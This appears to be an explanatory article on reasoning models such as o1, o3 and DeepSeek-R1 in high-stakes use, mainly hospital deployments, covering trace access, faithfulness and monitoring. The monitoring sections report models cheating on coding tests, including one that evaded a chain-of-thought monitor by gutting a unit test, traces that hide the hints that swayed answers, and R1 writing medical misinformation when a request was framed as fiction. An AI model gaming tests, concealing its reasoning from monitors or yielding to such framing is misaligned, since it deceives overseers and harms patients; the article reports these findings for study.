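# Reasoning models in high-stakes use, and how they are monitored

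## What reasoning models write, and who can read it

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, released a preview of its first one, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1 in January 2025, and OpenAI released o3 that April. Hospitals, courts, government offices, banks and software companies have since used or tested these models and their successors for work where an error can do serious harm.

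Researchers call the full text of a model's steps its chain of thought, or reasoning trace. This text is part of the appeal of reasoning models, because a doctor or an auditor can check the steps as well as the answer. Developers (the organisations that train the models) read it to catch misbehaviour. How much these readers learn depends on whether they see the original text and on how closely it reflects the way the model reached its answer.

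### From chat model to reasoning model

Language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. An older chat model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, usually starts its answer immediately. Its developer trained it to predict text and then to give replies that human raters liked. Users could often get better answers by asking the model to show its steps, but little of its training made it good at working through long problems.

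To get there, developers add reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. They use problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics question with a known result. The model writes many attempts at each problem, each with some steps and a final answer. The program marks the answers, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters to make text like that in the successful attempts more probable. This repeats over a great many problems. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), for instance, describes coding exercises in which the model receives a half-finished code repository and an instruction to make all the unit tests pass.

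Attempts that include checking, or that drop a bad approach, tend to score better, so models learn these habits without anyone programming them in. The resulting behaviour includes restating the question, trying several approaches and abandoning the ones that fail, according to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for customers of its Claude models.

In its simplest form, this training rewards only the final result and doesn't grade the steps for honesty or clarity. It therefore favors text that helps the model produce correct answers, whether or not that text accurately describes how the model works.

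Reasoning models also cost more to run. Each token takes another round of computation, and later tokens can draw on earlier ones, so the trace gives the model both a place to keep intermediate work and more computation to spend on the problem. OpenAI tells customers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem, and to reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together when they start out. A trace of 25,000 tokens would be about 19,000 English words and take more than an hour to read.

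To illustrate the different texts, suppose a doctor asks whether a 74-year-old woman who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, can have the antibiotic co-trimoxazole for a urinary infection.

| Trace | Summary | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Warfarin plus co-trimoxazole. Slows warfarin breakdown, bleeding risk goes up. Could give it anyway and recheck clotting in three days? Messy at home. Nitrofurantoin then, little effect on warfarin. Needs decent kidneys though. No eGFR in the note. 74, could be low. Assume it's fine. | I weighed the bleeding risk of combining co-trimoxazole with warfarin and compared other antibiotics. Nitrofurantoin looked like the safer choice. | Avoid co-trimoxazole, which raises the risk of bleeding with warfarin. Nitrofurantoin is a suitable alternative. |

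The eGFR measures kidney function, and nitrofurantoin works less well and does more harm in patients with weak kidneys. The model guessed a missing laboratory value, and the guess appears only in the trace. Nothing in the summary or the answer is false, but a doctor who saw only those two texts would not be prompted to look up the patient's last blood test.

### Who gets the original

DeepSeek published R1's parameters, so R1 is an open-weight model, one that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run. The trace comes out as ordinary text, which the deployer (the hospital or company using the model) can read, search and keep. DeepSeek's hosted service also returns the trace, in a separate field from the answer, according to *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's guide to its newer V4 models. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, are open-weight too, and whoever runs them can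 see everything they write. But in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, OpenAI ruled out giving the same access to its hosted models' traces "for the time being".

Users of o1 and o3 have only ever seen a shortened or rewritten summary of the reasoning trace, or nothing at all. OpenAI withholds the original trace and cited safety as the reason in *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*. The summary could also be missing. In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum titled *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, one customer reported that a single o3 response from August 2025 contained 12 empty summaries.

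OpenAI's rules have changed little for its current models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026. Other companies' software connects to these models through an API (a programming interface), and OpenAI never sends the raw trace through it. Customers get a summary only if they ask for one, and for the latest models they may have to complete verification first.

Anthropic reached a similar position in stages. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* records that Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning and that the Claude 4 models return a summary. From Claude Opus 4.7 onwards, the reasoning field is empty by default. Customers can still switch on a summary, written by a different model from the one that did the reasoning, but no setting returns the raw text. Several of Anthropic's newer models also write short progress notes between actions, addressed to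 the person watching. When summaries are switched on, the customer's software cannot distinguish these notes from summarised reasoning.

Google's policy is similar. In June 2026, the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series returned only the final output by default and provided summaries of their reasoning on request, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*.

A model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each turn, so somebody has to store it, whether or not it is displayed. OpenAI and Google can store it on their own servers. If an OpenAI customer declines storage, the API returns the reasoning encrypted, and the customer's software sends it back with the next request. Anthropic puts an encrypted copy of the full reasoning in each reasoning block it returns, including blocks that look empty. OpenAI counts its limits on reusing the encrypted items among its safeguards against distillation,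 the training of one model on another's output.

A hospital's logs may contain a complete record of what the model wrote about a patient, but only the developer can read it.

### Where R1, o1 and o3 stand in late 2026

OpenAI is retiring two of the three models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives o1 a shutdown date of 23 October 2026, and endoflife.date's *openai api models*, an independent tracker, lists it as ended on that day. The preview version of o1 had a shutdown date in July 2025. The API will stop serving o3 on 11 December 2026. In August OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as o3's replacement, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead.

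DeepSeek has replaced R1 in its own service. It first sold access to R1 under the name "deepseek-reasoner". By April 2026 that name pointed to a newer model, V4-Flash, and DeepSeek announced that the name would stop working on 24 July. But DeepSeek cannot recall parameters that other people have already downloaded. Anyone with a copy can keep running R1 for as long as they have a server for it, and an organisation that installed it in 2025 may see no reason to change.

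Results about these models still matter, partly because so much of the published evidence concerns them. A clinical study takes a year or more to design, run and publish, and by then the model it tested has usually been withdrawn. Error rates from o1 are a poor guide to those of GPT-6.2 Astra. The kinds of failure and the methods for finding them carry over better, since the newer models are also trained with reinforcement learning and also write traces. Outside teams will still be able to rerun R1 experiments on the same parameters, but to do so with o1 they would need a special arrangement with OpenAI, which says that some customers may be able to get dedicated capacity after a shutdown.

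### What counts as high stakes

A use is high-stakes when an error could do severe harm and would be hard to reverse or to catch in time. Severity alone is a poor guide because some harmful errors can be corrected. A bank that wrongly freezes an account causes distress, but it can usually unfreeze the account the next day. An appeal court can overturn a wrong judgment, though the defendant may be in prison until then. In the warfarin case, a laboratory can measure kidney function within hours, and a course of tablets lasting several days leaves time to switch. A wrong decision about a patient in an emergency department may be irreversible within an hour.

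An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code or changing files. It can delete a company's records in seconds, and whether the loss is an inconvenience or a disaster depends on whether a backup exists.

Of these considerations, the time an error takes to do damage matters most in deciding what kind of monitoring would help. If the damage takes days, a person can read the trace the next morning. If it takes seconds, a person or a program has to block the action before it happens, because reading the trace later can only help explain the loss.

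### Three uses of a trace

To check an answer, the doctor with the warfarin patient needs a text that is short enough to read between two appointments and contains the weak point. A summary can work if it keeps that weak point. In 2025 OpenAI suggested that a developer could have a separate model summarise or clean up the trace for users and leave the original unchanged. But the invented summary above is accurate and readable, yet useless for finding the missing test. A fluent account of the steps may also make a wrong answer more convincing than no account would.

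Detecting misconduct is a different task, and the reader is usually a machine. A monitor is a person, program or second model that examines a system's traces, actions or outputs for signs of trouble, such as cheating on a task or deceiving a user. OpenAI used GPT-4o to monitor a reasoning model during training. GPT-4o caught far more cheating when it had the traces as well as the actions, because the traces often stated the plan explicitly ("Let's hack" was a common phrase). This kind of monitor needs a large amount of raw trace text, which the developer has. A bank that uses the same model through the API can run its own monitor only on summaries and on what the model does.

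After an accident, investigators want to know what information the model had, what it wrote, what it then did and in which order. The trace is useful to them only if somebody stored it at the time, together with the inputs and the actions. A hospital that runs R1 and keeps its logs can give the full record to an investigator, who can run the case again. A hospital that used o1 depends on OpenAI for a readable copy of the trace, if one still exists, and can no longer simply ask the model the same question again.

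### Faithfulness and monitorability

In all three uses, the reader hopes that the trace is related to the answer. Faithfulness is how closely the trace matches what determined that answer. In *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) distinguish traces that are part of the computation from rationalisations, which are plausible stories the model produces when the answer is already fixed. They write that practitioners in high-stakes settings often inspect traces to check a decision, and may mistake a rationalisation for part of the computation.

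One way to test whether an answer depends on the trace is to insert a mistake halfway through the trace and see whether the answer changes. Li and colleagues did this with Qwen 3-4B, a small open-weight model, on invented requests to a music assistant, some of them harmful. They also tracked the model's internal numerical state from step to step. When the answer depended on the trace, the inserted mistake shifted that state for many steps afterwards. Otherwise, the effect was small and soon faded. This is one small model on synthetic data, so the results can't be used to estimate how often each kind of trace occurs in the systems hospitals use. But they do mean that a single model can write both kinds, and that someone who has only the text has no simple way to tell which kind it is.

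Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect a given behaviour from the material it receives. A trace can be monitorable for a behaviour without being faithful, as a variation on the warfarin case shows. Suppose the doctor had also mentioned that her ward normally uses nitrofurantoin, and the model would have recommended another drug without that remark. The trace never mentions the remark, so it is unfaithful about the reason that decided the recommendation. But a monitor checking for advice that rests on missing test results would still flag the line "Assume it's fine", so the trace is monitorable for that behaviour. A trace can also be faithful but hard to monitor, if it gives the true reason in a shorthand that no monitor recognises.

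Monitorability also depends on what the monitor can see besides the trace. In one of OpenAI's experiments, the developers penalised a model during training whenever the monitor flagged its trace. One trace from the resulting model discusses at length where a counter goes wrong and, near the end, briefly mentions adapting the test. The code that follows removes the test's only real check, so the test passes whatever the program does. A monitor with access to the code would have had a fair chance of noticing. This one had only the trace, and OpenAI wrote that this kind of cheating was possible only for that reason. A detection rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which behaviour the monitor was looking for and whether it had the trace, the actions or both.

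## DeepSeek-R1 in Chinese hospitals

On 10 February 2025, within a month of R1's release, the Third Affiliated Hospital of Sun Yat-sen University became the first of China's 100 top-ranked hospitals to install a DeepSeek model. By 10 March, 33 of the 100 had one. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) cites a search from early May 2025 that found DeepSeek in more than 820 Chinese hospitals.

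The leading hospitals that disclosed their set-up all run R1 on machines they control, although one also uses a cloud service. The reasoning traces stay with the hospital and DeepSeek receives nothing, so it cannot notice when R1 makes mistakes there.

### What the hospitals disclosed

Most of what outsiders know about these installations comes from the hospitals' own announcements. For *Promoting Responsible DeepSeek Deployment in Health Care* (2025), Jiang, Wang and colleagues searched the official websites and WeChat accounts of the top 100 hospitals in a 2023 ranking in May 2025 and updated the search in late June. They left out announcements that only described plans or training courses. They found 58 deployments in 48 hospitals.

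Hospitals named R1 as the model in 26 of the 58 deployments (45%) and gave no version for the other 32. None named V3, DeepSeek's chat model. R1's actual share may be much higher.

According to their announcements, hospitals intended 35 of the deployments to help with diagnosis and 23 to recommend treatments or drugs. Clinical paperwork (29) and patient appointments (28) were also common, and many deployments had several uses. These plans are more ambitious than using DeepSeek mainly for low-risk work such as drafting notes, a possibility Jiang and colleagues had considered.

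| What the hospital disclosed | Deployments (of 58) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| That it had assessed the model before use | 21 | 36% |
| Results of that assessment | 13 | 22% |
| Risks of using the model | 5 | 9% |
| Test cases and methods | 0 | 0% |

Twelve of the 13 published results were accuracy figures, and the other was a response time. Hospitals reported 90% to 100% accuracy in diagnosis. In research studies that checked DeepSeek models' diagnoses against known correct ones, accuracy ranged from 62% to 89%. The hospitals may have used easier cases or more generous marking, but outsiders can't tell because the hospitals published no methods.

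Accuracy figures are also less precise when they come from few test cases. If a hospital tested DeepSeek-R1 on 21 cases, the median number in the research studies, and the model got 19 right, the hospital could report 90% accuracy, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 97%.

An announcement on WeChat is partly publicity, and few of a hospital's doctors may use the model it announces. The hospital may also have tested the model carefully without mentioning it, but the timing makes thorough testing unlikely in many places. The first evaluation of DeepSeek in health care was published on 28 February 2025, and only one more appeared before April. Hospitals that installed the model by 10 March had almost no outside evidence and only a few weeks to gather their own.

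### The warning and the case for adoption

In 2025, Chinese medical researchers objected to how quickly hospitals were adopting DeepSeek. According to Jiang and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues warned that using it on patients without a full evaluation endangers clinical decisions. Zeng and colleagues also described competitive pressure, amplified by social media, on hospitals not to look technologically backward. Hospitals were connecting DeepSeek to their information systems, while China's rules dealt mainly with AI suppliers and placed few direct constraints on the hospitals using it.

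The arguments for adopting DeepSeek-R1 are privacy, cost and control. Proprietary models usually run on the developer's servers, so hospitals that use them have to send patient data outside. Because DeepSeek-R1 has open weights, a hospital can run it on its own servers and keep the data there. *Applications of DeepSeek in Medicine*, a 2026 review, adds that DeepSeek is cheap and that hospitals can adapt it to their own needs.

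Hospitals also seem to lose little accuracy by choosing R1 over the proprietary models of the time. Yang and colleagues took real inpatient records from 10 Chinese hospitals, removed the diagnoses from the admission notes, and asked seven models to supply them. Specialist doctors marked the answers without knowing which model had written them. R1 gave a fully correct diagnosis in 30 of 47 cases, as did a reasoning version of GPT-4o that the team used through Microsoft's Copilot. V3 was fully correct in 28. The differences among the seven models were not statistically significant.

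The same result is a reason for caution, since R1's diagnosis was not fully correct in 17 of the 47 cases. No model got more than three cases completely wrong, so most of these 17 diagnoses were partly right. The test also differed from hospital use because the researchers translated the Chinese records into English and used DeepSeek's hosted service instead of a hospital's own installation.

Privacy is a good reason to run a model locally, but running it locally doesn't make its advice more accurate. A hospital could have kept its data in-house and still begun with a trial in which R1 worked on real cases and nobody acted on its output. R1's low cost makes such a trial easier to afford.

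### R1 as a proofreader

A hospital in Guangzhou has tested R1 on a narrower task, checking emergency radiology reports for errors. These reports contain findings, which describe the images, and an impression, which gives the radiologist's conclusion. Even if the radiologist read the scan correctly, the report can contain mistakes, such as placing an injury in the left little finger in the findings and in the right one in the impression. A senior colleague can reread each report, but busy emergency departments often lack the time.

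In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model* (2026), Shen, Wu and colleagues planted 127 errors in half of a set of 200 expert-checked reports and gave all 200 to five models. DeepSeek-R1 found 65 of the errors, DeepSeek-V3 47 and GPT-4o 42. R1's lead over GPT-4o was statistically significant, but its lead over V3 was not.

The researchers then added six example reports to R1's instructions, five of them with errors explained. In 100 reports with 64 planted errors, R1 found 39 without the examples and 54 with them. Twelve radiologists read the same reports, six of them under conditions meant to match R1's test with examples. The table compares those six with R1.

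| Reader | Planted errors found (of 64) | Share of flags that were real errors |
|---|---|---|
| R1 with examples | 54 | 92% |
| Two senior radiologists | 60 and 54 | 97% and 93% |
| Two attending radiologists | 45 and 44 | 92% and 92% |
| Two residents (doctors in training) | 34 and 33 | 90% and 87% |

R1 did significantly better than the residents. Its differences from the other four could be due to chance. On 100 reports from two other hospitals, it found 95% of 60 errors. These are good results, but the radiologists had only the text, without the images, and half of the reports contained errors, far more than in ordinary work.

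In the last stage, which was closer to practice, Shen and colleagues ran R1 on 800 real reports that had not yet been reviewed, and two senior radiologists judged whether the errors it flagged were real. R1 flagged 207 reports. The error was real in 117 of them and a false alarm in the other 90, so R1's precision, the share of flagged cases that are real problems, was 56.5%.

R1 flagged about one report in four, with 10 false alarms for every 13 real errors it found. If a radiologist needs one minute to check each flag, the 207 flags would take about three and a half hours, including an hour and a half on false alarms. The fastest radiologist in the study took 109 seconds to proofread a report, so reading all 800 would take about 24 hours. Even with many false alarms, R1 could save a department a lot of work.

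The false alarms were also fairly mild. None were based on findings that R1 had invented. Many were suggestions to add a minor observation to the impression, and acting on 17 of the 90 false alarms would have improved the report anyway.

Precision fell from 92% in the test with planted errors to 56.5% in real reports, for two reasons. Errors were less common in the real reports, where R1 found about 15 per 100, compared with 54 per 100 in the test. False alarms also rose from 5 to 11 per 100 reports. A department that planned its staffing from the test would have expected about 40 false alarms in 800 reports but received 90.

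Recall, the share of real problems that a monitor flags, is unknown for the real reports because the study does not give the number of errors R1 missed in the 593 reports it left unflagged. The overall error rate in the study, 14.6%, is 117 divided by 800, which assumes that R1 missed nothing. If R1 caught 84% of the real errors, as it did in the planted test, it missed about 22.

Shen and colleagues expect radiologists to stop rereading every report and check only R1's alerts, so any error R1 misses would probably go unnoticed. To measure how many errors R1 misses, the department would have to keep rereading a random sample of unflagged reports.

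### What R1's clinical traces contain

A radiologist can check a flag by looking at the report, but diagnostic advice is harder to check. R1's trace is supposed to help. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* (Moëll, Sand Aronsson and Akbar, 2025) audited R1's traces on 100 questions drawn at random from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical board exam questions. R1 answered 93 correctly, and a clinician on the research team examined the reasoning behind the seven wrong answers.

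Two of the seven were mistakes about the order of treatment. One question described a man whose leg had suddenly lost its blood supply. R1 recognised the problem and its likely cause, but chose surgery when it should have started with heparin, an anticoagulant. In the other question, R1 chose surgery for a stable infant with a heart defect, when doctors would have tried a drug first.

The remaining errors had little in common. R1 gave too much weight to a normal iron test, mistook an effect of a lung disease for its cause, and confused the properties of two enzymes. It also abandoned a cholesterol drug because of a side effect that ibuprofen could have controlled. The researchers rated two of the seven errors, including the heparin case, as high risk, meaning that a patient could lose a limb or die within hours or days if a doctor followed the advice.

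The other high-risk error concerned a three-week-old baby who was vomiting bile. R1's trace reached the right cause, option A, but R1 then answered B. A doctor who saw only the answer would have been misled, but might have spotted the contradiction by reading the trace. The researchers also classify this case as anchoring, which means fixing on a first diagnosis and ignoring later evidence, but that is hard to reconcile with a trace that ended on the right answer. They took their categories from research on human error and acknowledge that they inferred them from the text alone.

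Traces averaged 8,118 characters for wrong answers and 3,648 for right ones. Moëll and colleagues suggest that a trace under about 5,000 characters is a sign of a reliable answer. A program could easily check this, but the averages and spreads they report imply, very roughly, that flagging longer traces would catch five of the seven wrong answers along with about 20 right ones, so only about one in five flagged answers would be wrong. The best cut-off could also be quite different for another set of questions, since this one is based on only seven errors.

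Moëll and colleagues also acknowledge that all the questions came from one dataset and that only one medical expert reviewed the reasoning. Exam questions are also easier than real cases because they contain the relevant facts and a list of possible answers. The admission notes that Yang and colleagues used had no such list, and R1 scored 64% on them.

A much larger experiment suggests that written reasoning can even make models perform somewhat worse on real clinical text. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks based on health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. Each model did the tasks twice, once told to return only the answer and once told to work step by step. The step-by-step instruction lowered the scores of 82 models, including R1, which dropped from 44.2 to 42.1 out of 100.

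R1 normally writes a trace even when the user asks only for the answer, so the experiment measured the effect of also asking for steps. It cannot show that R1 would do better without a trace. But a doctor who asks R1 to include its reasoning in the answer, so they can check it, may get a slightly less accurate answer.

Wu and colleagues also studied the length of the written reasoning in four other models. Scores were lower when the reasoning was longer, partly because hard cases take more steps. But the longer the reasoning, the worse the models did compared with answering the same cases directly, so case difficulty cannot be the whole explanation. Reasoning that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations. A clinician who reviewed a sample found models mistaking a patient's past conditions for current ones.

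### What a doctor can check by reading

A doctor with the trace and the patient's record can check whether R1 copied a laboratory value correctly, treated an old illness as a present one, or guessed a missing result, as in the warfarin example. She can also check whether the answer matches the conclusion of the trace, which would have exposed the error about the vomiting baby. She can do all this without trusting the trace as an account of how R1 works.

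How well a doctor can check the medical argument depends on her own knowledge. In the heparin case, the model identified the condition, graded its severity and stressed the urgency in its trace. A vascular surgeon would notice that the first treatment was missing. Junior doctors who do not know the protocol most need the help, but they might find the argument persuasive.

Omissions are hard to find because the output contains no wrong statement to correct. Across the seven models that Yang and colleagues tested, about half of the partly correct diagnoses left out one of the patient's conditions. In one example, a model diagnosed acute heart failure but missed the patient's high blood pressure. To catch such an omission, a doctor has to read the patient's record herself, preferably before reading the model's trace.

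She also cannot tell from the text whether the trace is faithful. In Anthropic's tests, when a hint changed R1's answer, R1 disclosed using it only 39% of the time. A trace without errors is therefore weak evidence that nothing improper influenced the advice.

A doctor who sees dozens of patients a day will read some traces and skip most because of the time it takes. In the audit, the average trace behind a correct answer was about 600 English words and would take two to three minutes to read. The average trace behind a wrong answer would take more than five minutes. A hospital should therefore decide which cases require a doctor to read the trace, starting with those where a mistake would be hard to reverse.

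A second model could help to choose which of R1's answers to check. When Moëll and colleagues gave GPT-4o the seven questions R1 got wrong, it answered six correctly, so comparing the two models' answers would have exposed most of R1's errors. They did not give GPT-4o the other 93 questions, so it is unknown how often the comparison would have flagged a correct answer from R1. A hospital that wants to keep its data in-house would have to run the second model locally too.

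### What falls to the hospital

A developer that hosts its own model can look for failures across all its customers and fix the model for everyone at once. DeepSeek can do neither for a copy of R1 that a hospital runs on its own servers. If R1 repeatedly gives bad advice about a particular drug in one hospital, only that hospital can notice, and other hospitals will learn of the problem only if it reports it.

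The hospital has to start by logging the patient information and instructions R1 received, its full trace and answer, the exact version of the model, and what the doctor then did. In the case of the vomiting baby, the trace lets an investigator see that R1 reached the right diagnosis in its reasoning but gave a different one in its answer. Without the trace, the error would look like a gap in medical knowledge, which calls for a different remedy. Traces also contain patient data, so the hospital must protect them as carefully as the medical record.

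Someone then has to check those records for errors. Jiang and colleagues recommend that hospitals give users a way to report errors and set formal criteria for reviewing decisions made with AI. Doctors can't report mistakes they didn't notice, so reviewers also need a random sample of cases with no reported errors. Few of the leading hospitals had announced such measures by mid-2025. Fudan University Children's Hospital said it was monitoring DeepSeek's use in clinical decisions but gave no details. Five hospitals described measures to manage risk, and only one of them said that a physician must bear final responsibility.

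Version control is difficult because "R1" can refer to very different models. The full R1 has 671 billion parameters, but DeepSeek released much smaller models trained on its output. *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare* (2026), for example, compares the full model with a small local version called DeepSeek-R1:8b. In the tests by Wu and colleagues, the full R1 scored 44.2 when asked only for the answer, a 70-billion-parameter version 39.8, and a 14-billion-parameter version 34.3. Jiang and colleagues list the model names that hospitals announced but not the sizes. A hospital that installs a small version and relies on published results for the full one will expect too much of it.

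The hospital's own changes also matter. Some of the leading hospitals said they had selected training data for their model, and one had trained it further on written reasoning, so these models are no longer the R1 that outside researchers tested. The instructions count as part of the version too, because in the radiology study, adding six example reports to them raised the share of planted errors that R1 found from 61% to 84% without any change to the model.

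After each such change, the hospital should rerun a fixed set of its own cases and compare the results. It should also repeat the test at intervals even if the system hasn't changed, because treatment guidelines and the mix of patients change over time. The set needs to be large. R1 diagnosed 30 of 47 cases correctly, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from about 50% to 76%, so a test of that size could easily miss a serious decline. A hospital would need several hundred cases to detect a fall in accuracy from 90% to 85% with any confidence.

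Hospitals that let patients use R1 have to guard against misuse too. Yang and colleagues chose 14 dubious or false medical claims, including that smoking is good for health, and sent R1 50 requests, each for convincing text supporting one of the claims. R1 complied with 12 requests immediately and with another 37 when told that the text was for a work of fiction. They tested DeepSeek's hosted service, where the developer can add filters or block an account. A hospital that runs R1 on its own server has to build and maintain any such protection itself.

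## OpenAI's o1 on emergency department records

Doctors cannot see o1's reasoning trace, as they can with R1, so they have to judge the model by its answers. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues attempted this in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, a widely reported paper published in *Science* on 30 April 2026. They compared OpenAI's o1 series with hundreds of physicians in six experiments. Five used written cases and o1-preview. The sixth used the full o1 and the records of 76 real patients from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

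| Experiment | o1-preview or o1 | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| 143 published case conferences | Correct diagnosis listed in 78% | Less accurate on a subset of 101 cases |
| Written reasoning, 20 teaching cases in four stages | Full marks on 78 of 80 answers | Attending physicians 28 of 80, residents 16 of 72 |
| Management, 5 cases | Median score 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| Diagnosis, 6 unpublished cases | Median score 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
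| Estimating the probability of disease, 5 cases | Similar to GPT-4, slightly better overall | Estimates varied far more |
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | Exact or very close diagnosis in 67% | 55% and 50% (two physicians) |

Brodeur and colleagues write that the model outperformed physicians in all the experiments, but the evidence is much stronger in some than in others. On the six unpublished cases, its estimated lead over doctors using conventional resources was 20 points, with a 95% confidence interval from slightly below zero to 41, so chance could explain it. The 2024 preprint by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues had a bolder title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, but the team dropped "superhuman" before publication.

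The case conferences came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, so some of them might have been in o1-preview's training data. The model was correct on 80% of the cases from before its training cutoff and 74% of the later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Memorization is therefore unlikely to explain most of the result.

### Seventy-six patients, three moments

For the emergency experiment, the team randomly selected patients who arrived during a two-week period and were then admitted to a general medical ward or intensive care. They used the text of each patient's record at three points. At triage, the record contained little more than the patient's age, sex, complaint and vital signs, with a nurse's note and presumptive diagnosis. The second version added the emergency doctor's history, examination and thinking, along with laboratory results and imaging reports.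 The third added the admitting team's notes.

At each moment, o1, GPT-4o and two attending physicians (fully qualified specialists) in internal medicine listed up to five possible diagnoses. Two other attendings had read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, to settle the final diagnosis. They scored every list from 0 to 5, and a 4 or 5 meant the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

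To hide who had written each list, a program reduced the answers to disease names and a second language model spelled out the abbreviations. When asked who had written each list, one grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. The graders gave the same score only 54% of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion.

| Moment | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
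|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to the ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences at the first two moments and none at admission. With only 76 patients, the percentages are imprecise, and o1's true accuracy at triage could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 77%, and the first physician's from 44% to 66%. The comparison is somewhat firmer than those overlapping ranges suggest, because everyone assessed the same patients. o1 was right about nine more patients than the better physician at triage and two more at admission. The two physicians also differed by up to seven patients, and we can't learn much about doctors in general from two of them.

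Kristen Panthagani, an emergency medicine resident, objected that the doctors compared with o1 weren't emergency doctors. In *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, published in her newsletter You Can Know Things, she pointed out that the gap closed at admission, the stage that internists normally handle. She also argued that the experiment was wrong to score doctors on whether they listed the final diagnosis, because an emergency doctor's first job is to find whatever could kill the patient. For a patient with chest pain, an emergency doctor lists a heart attack ahead of heartburn even if heartburn is more likely, so a good list can miss the final diagnosis.

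She would rather know how often the model misses deadly conditions. The closest figure comes from the teaching cases, where o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. It did not do significantly better than GPT-4, the attendings or the residents, and the figure is based on 18 cases.

All 76 patients were admitted to the hospital, where other doctors would examine them again. The experiment included no one whom the emergency department sent home. A missed diagnosis can do the most harm in that group because those patients may not see another doctor for days.

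### What the reasoning score measures

The most lopsided result was in quality of reasoning. Physicians scored o1-preview's answers to the teaching cases with R-IDEA, a 10-point scale for how well a doctor documents clinical reasoning, and gave 78 of the 80 answers full marks.

According to the preprint's methods, the team asked o1-preview for a summary of the problem, a ranked list of diagnoses and a justification, and graders scored those. The graders did not see the model's reasoning trace, which OpenAI withholds. In the emergency department experiment, they saw only the names of diseases.

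A high R-IDEA score therefore means that o1-preview writes excellent case notes, but it is weak evidence of how the model reached its conclusions. The written justification could be a rationalisation, or could omit a guess that the model made in its trace, as the answer in the warfarin example did, and still get full marks. A doctor who guesses well and documents carefully could also get full marks, but a colleague can question that doctor afterwards.

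The scale may also exaggerate the gap between o1-preview and the doctors, because it rewards complete documentation, which a model produces easily but a busy doctor needs several minutes to write. The doctors' scores came from an earlier study, so the graders marked only the model's answers and could not do so blind, unlike the graders of the emergency cases, who did.

### Good plans and too many tests

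The five management cases test decisions made after diagnosis. Each consists of a description of a patient and a series of questions about what to do. A panel of 25 physicians helped develop the cases and the marking scheme. On these cases, o1-preview scored 48 points higher than doctors with conventional resources, with a confidence interval from 38 to 59. The lead is too large to be explained by chance, but five cases can't cover much of medicine, and the comparison was again with doctors from an earlier study.

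A marking scheme that awards points for good suggestions may not account for the number of unneeded ones. In the case conferences, o1-preview also had to say which tests to order next. Graders judged its plan correct in 87.5% of cases and helpful in another 11%. In one case printed in the preprint, a patient had suspected Crohn's disease, and the hospital began with a CT scan of the bowel. The model proposed about 30 tests, including a colonoscopy and, if indicated, a bone marrow biopsy, plus four specialist consultations. The graders rated this plan helpful. In another case, the model listed 20 tests but left out the one that mattered, a blood ammonia level.

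Brodeur has said that the model tends to suggest unnecessary tests that could do more harm than good, according to Angelo (2026), in *A Harvard study just found AI can now out-diagnose physicians*. One reason may be that it sometimes overestimates the probability of disease. In a case about urinary infection, the chance of disease after a positive test was at most about 8%, but the median estimate was 90% from o1-preview and 80% from clinicians. Anyone who believed either number would probably treat the patient. The model was far more accurate than the clinicians in a heart case, where it estimated 11% and they estimated 70%. The true range was 2% to 11%.

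### No patient's care changed

The study tested o1 retrospectively, using only text, with no scans or audio of patients. The treating doctors did not receive the model's suggestions, and the team did not measure outcomes. Adam Rodman, a senior author, told Narang, for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the study validates the models' diagnostic performance but doesn't mean "that just deploying it makes a difference in patient care". He also doubts that o1 would have done so well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital, according to Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026).

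Brodeur and colleagues call for prospective trials, in which researchers decide in advance what to measure and then follow patients as their doctors use the model. Only such a trial can show whether a doctor notices a good suggestion, ignores a bad one, or orders many more tests. Brodeur and colleagues also want hospitals to monitor safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy.

Rodman also told *The Guardian* that there is no formal framework for accountability when an AI system makes a diagnosis, Angelo reports. With a closed model, the facts an investigator would need are also divided among different organizations. The developer holds the trace, and only the hospital learns what happened to the patient. If the hospital buys a finished product, the vendor chooses the model and writes its instructions.

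### Closed models in clinics in 2026

Medical use of AI has outpaced the trials. Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) write in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* that health systems and vendors have begun to deploy language models that suggest diagnoses and plan tests. Angelo reports that some emergency departments use generative AI for note-taking, a less risky task, while in Utah an AI system prescribes medicine without a physician's involvement.

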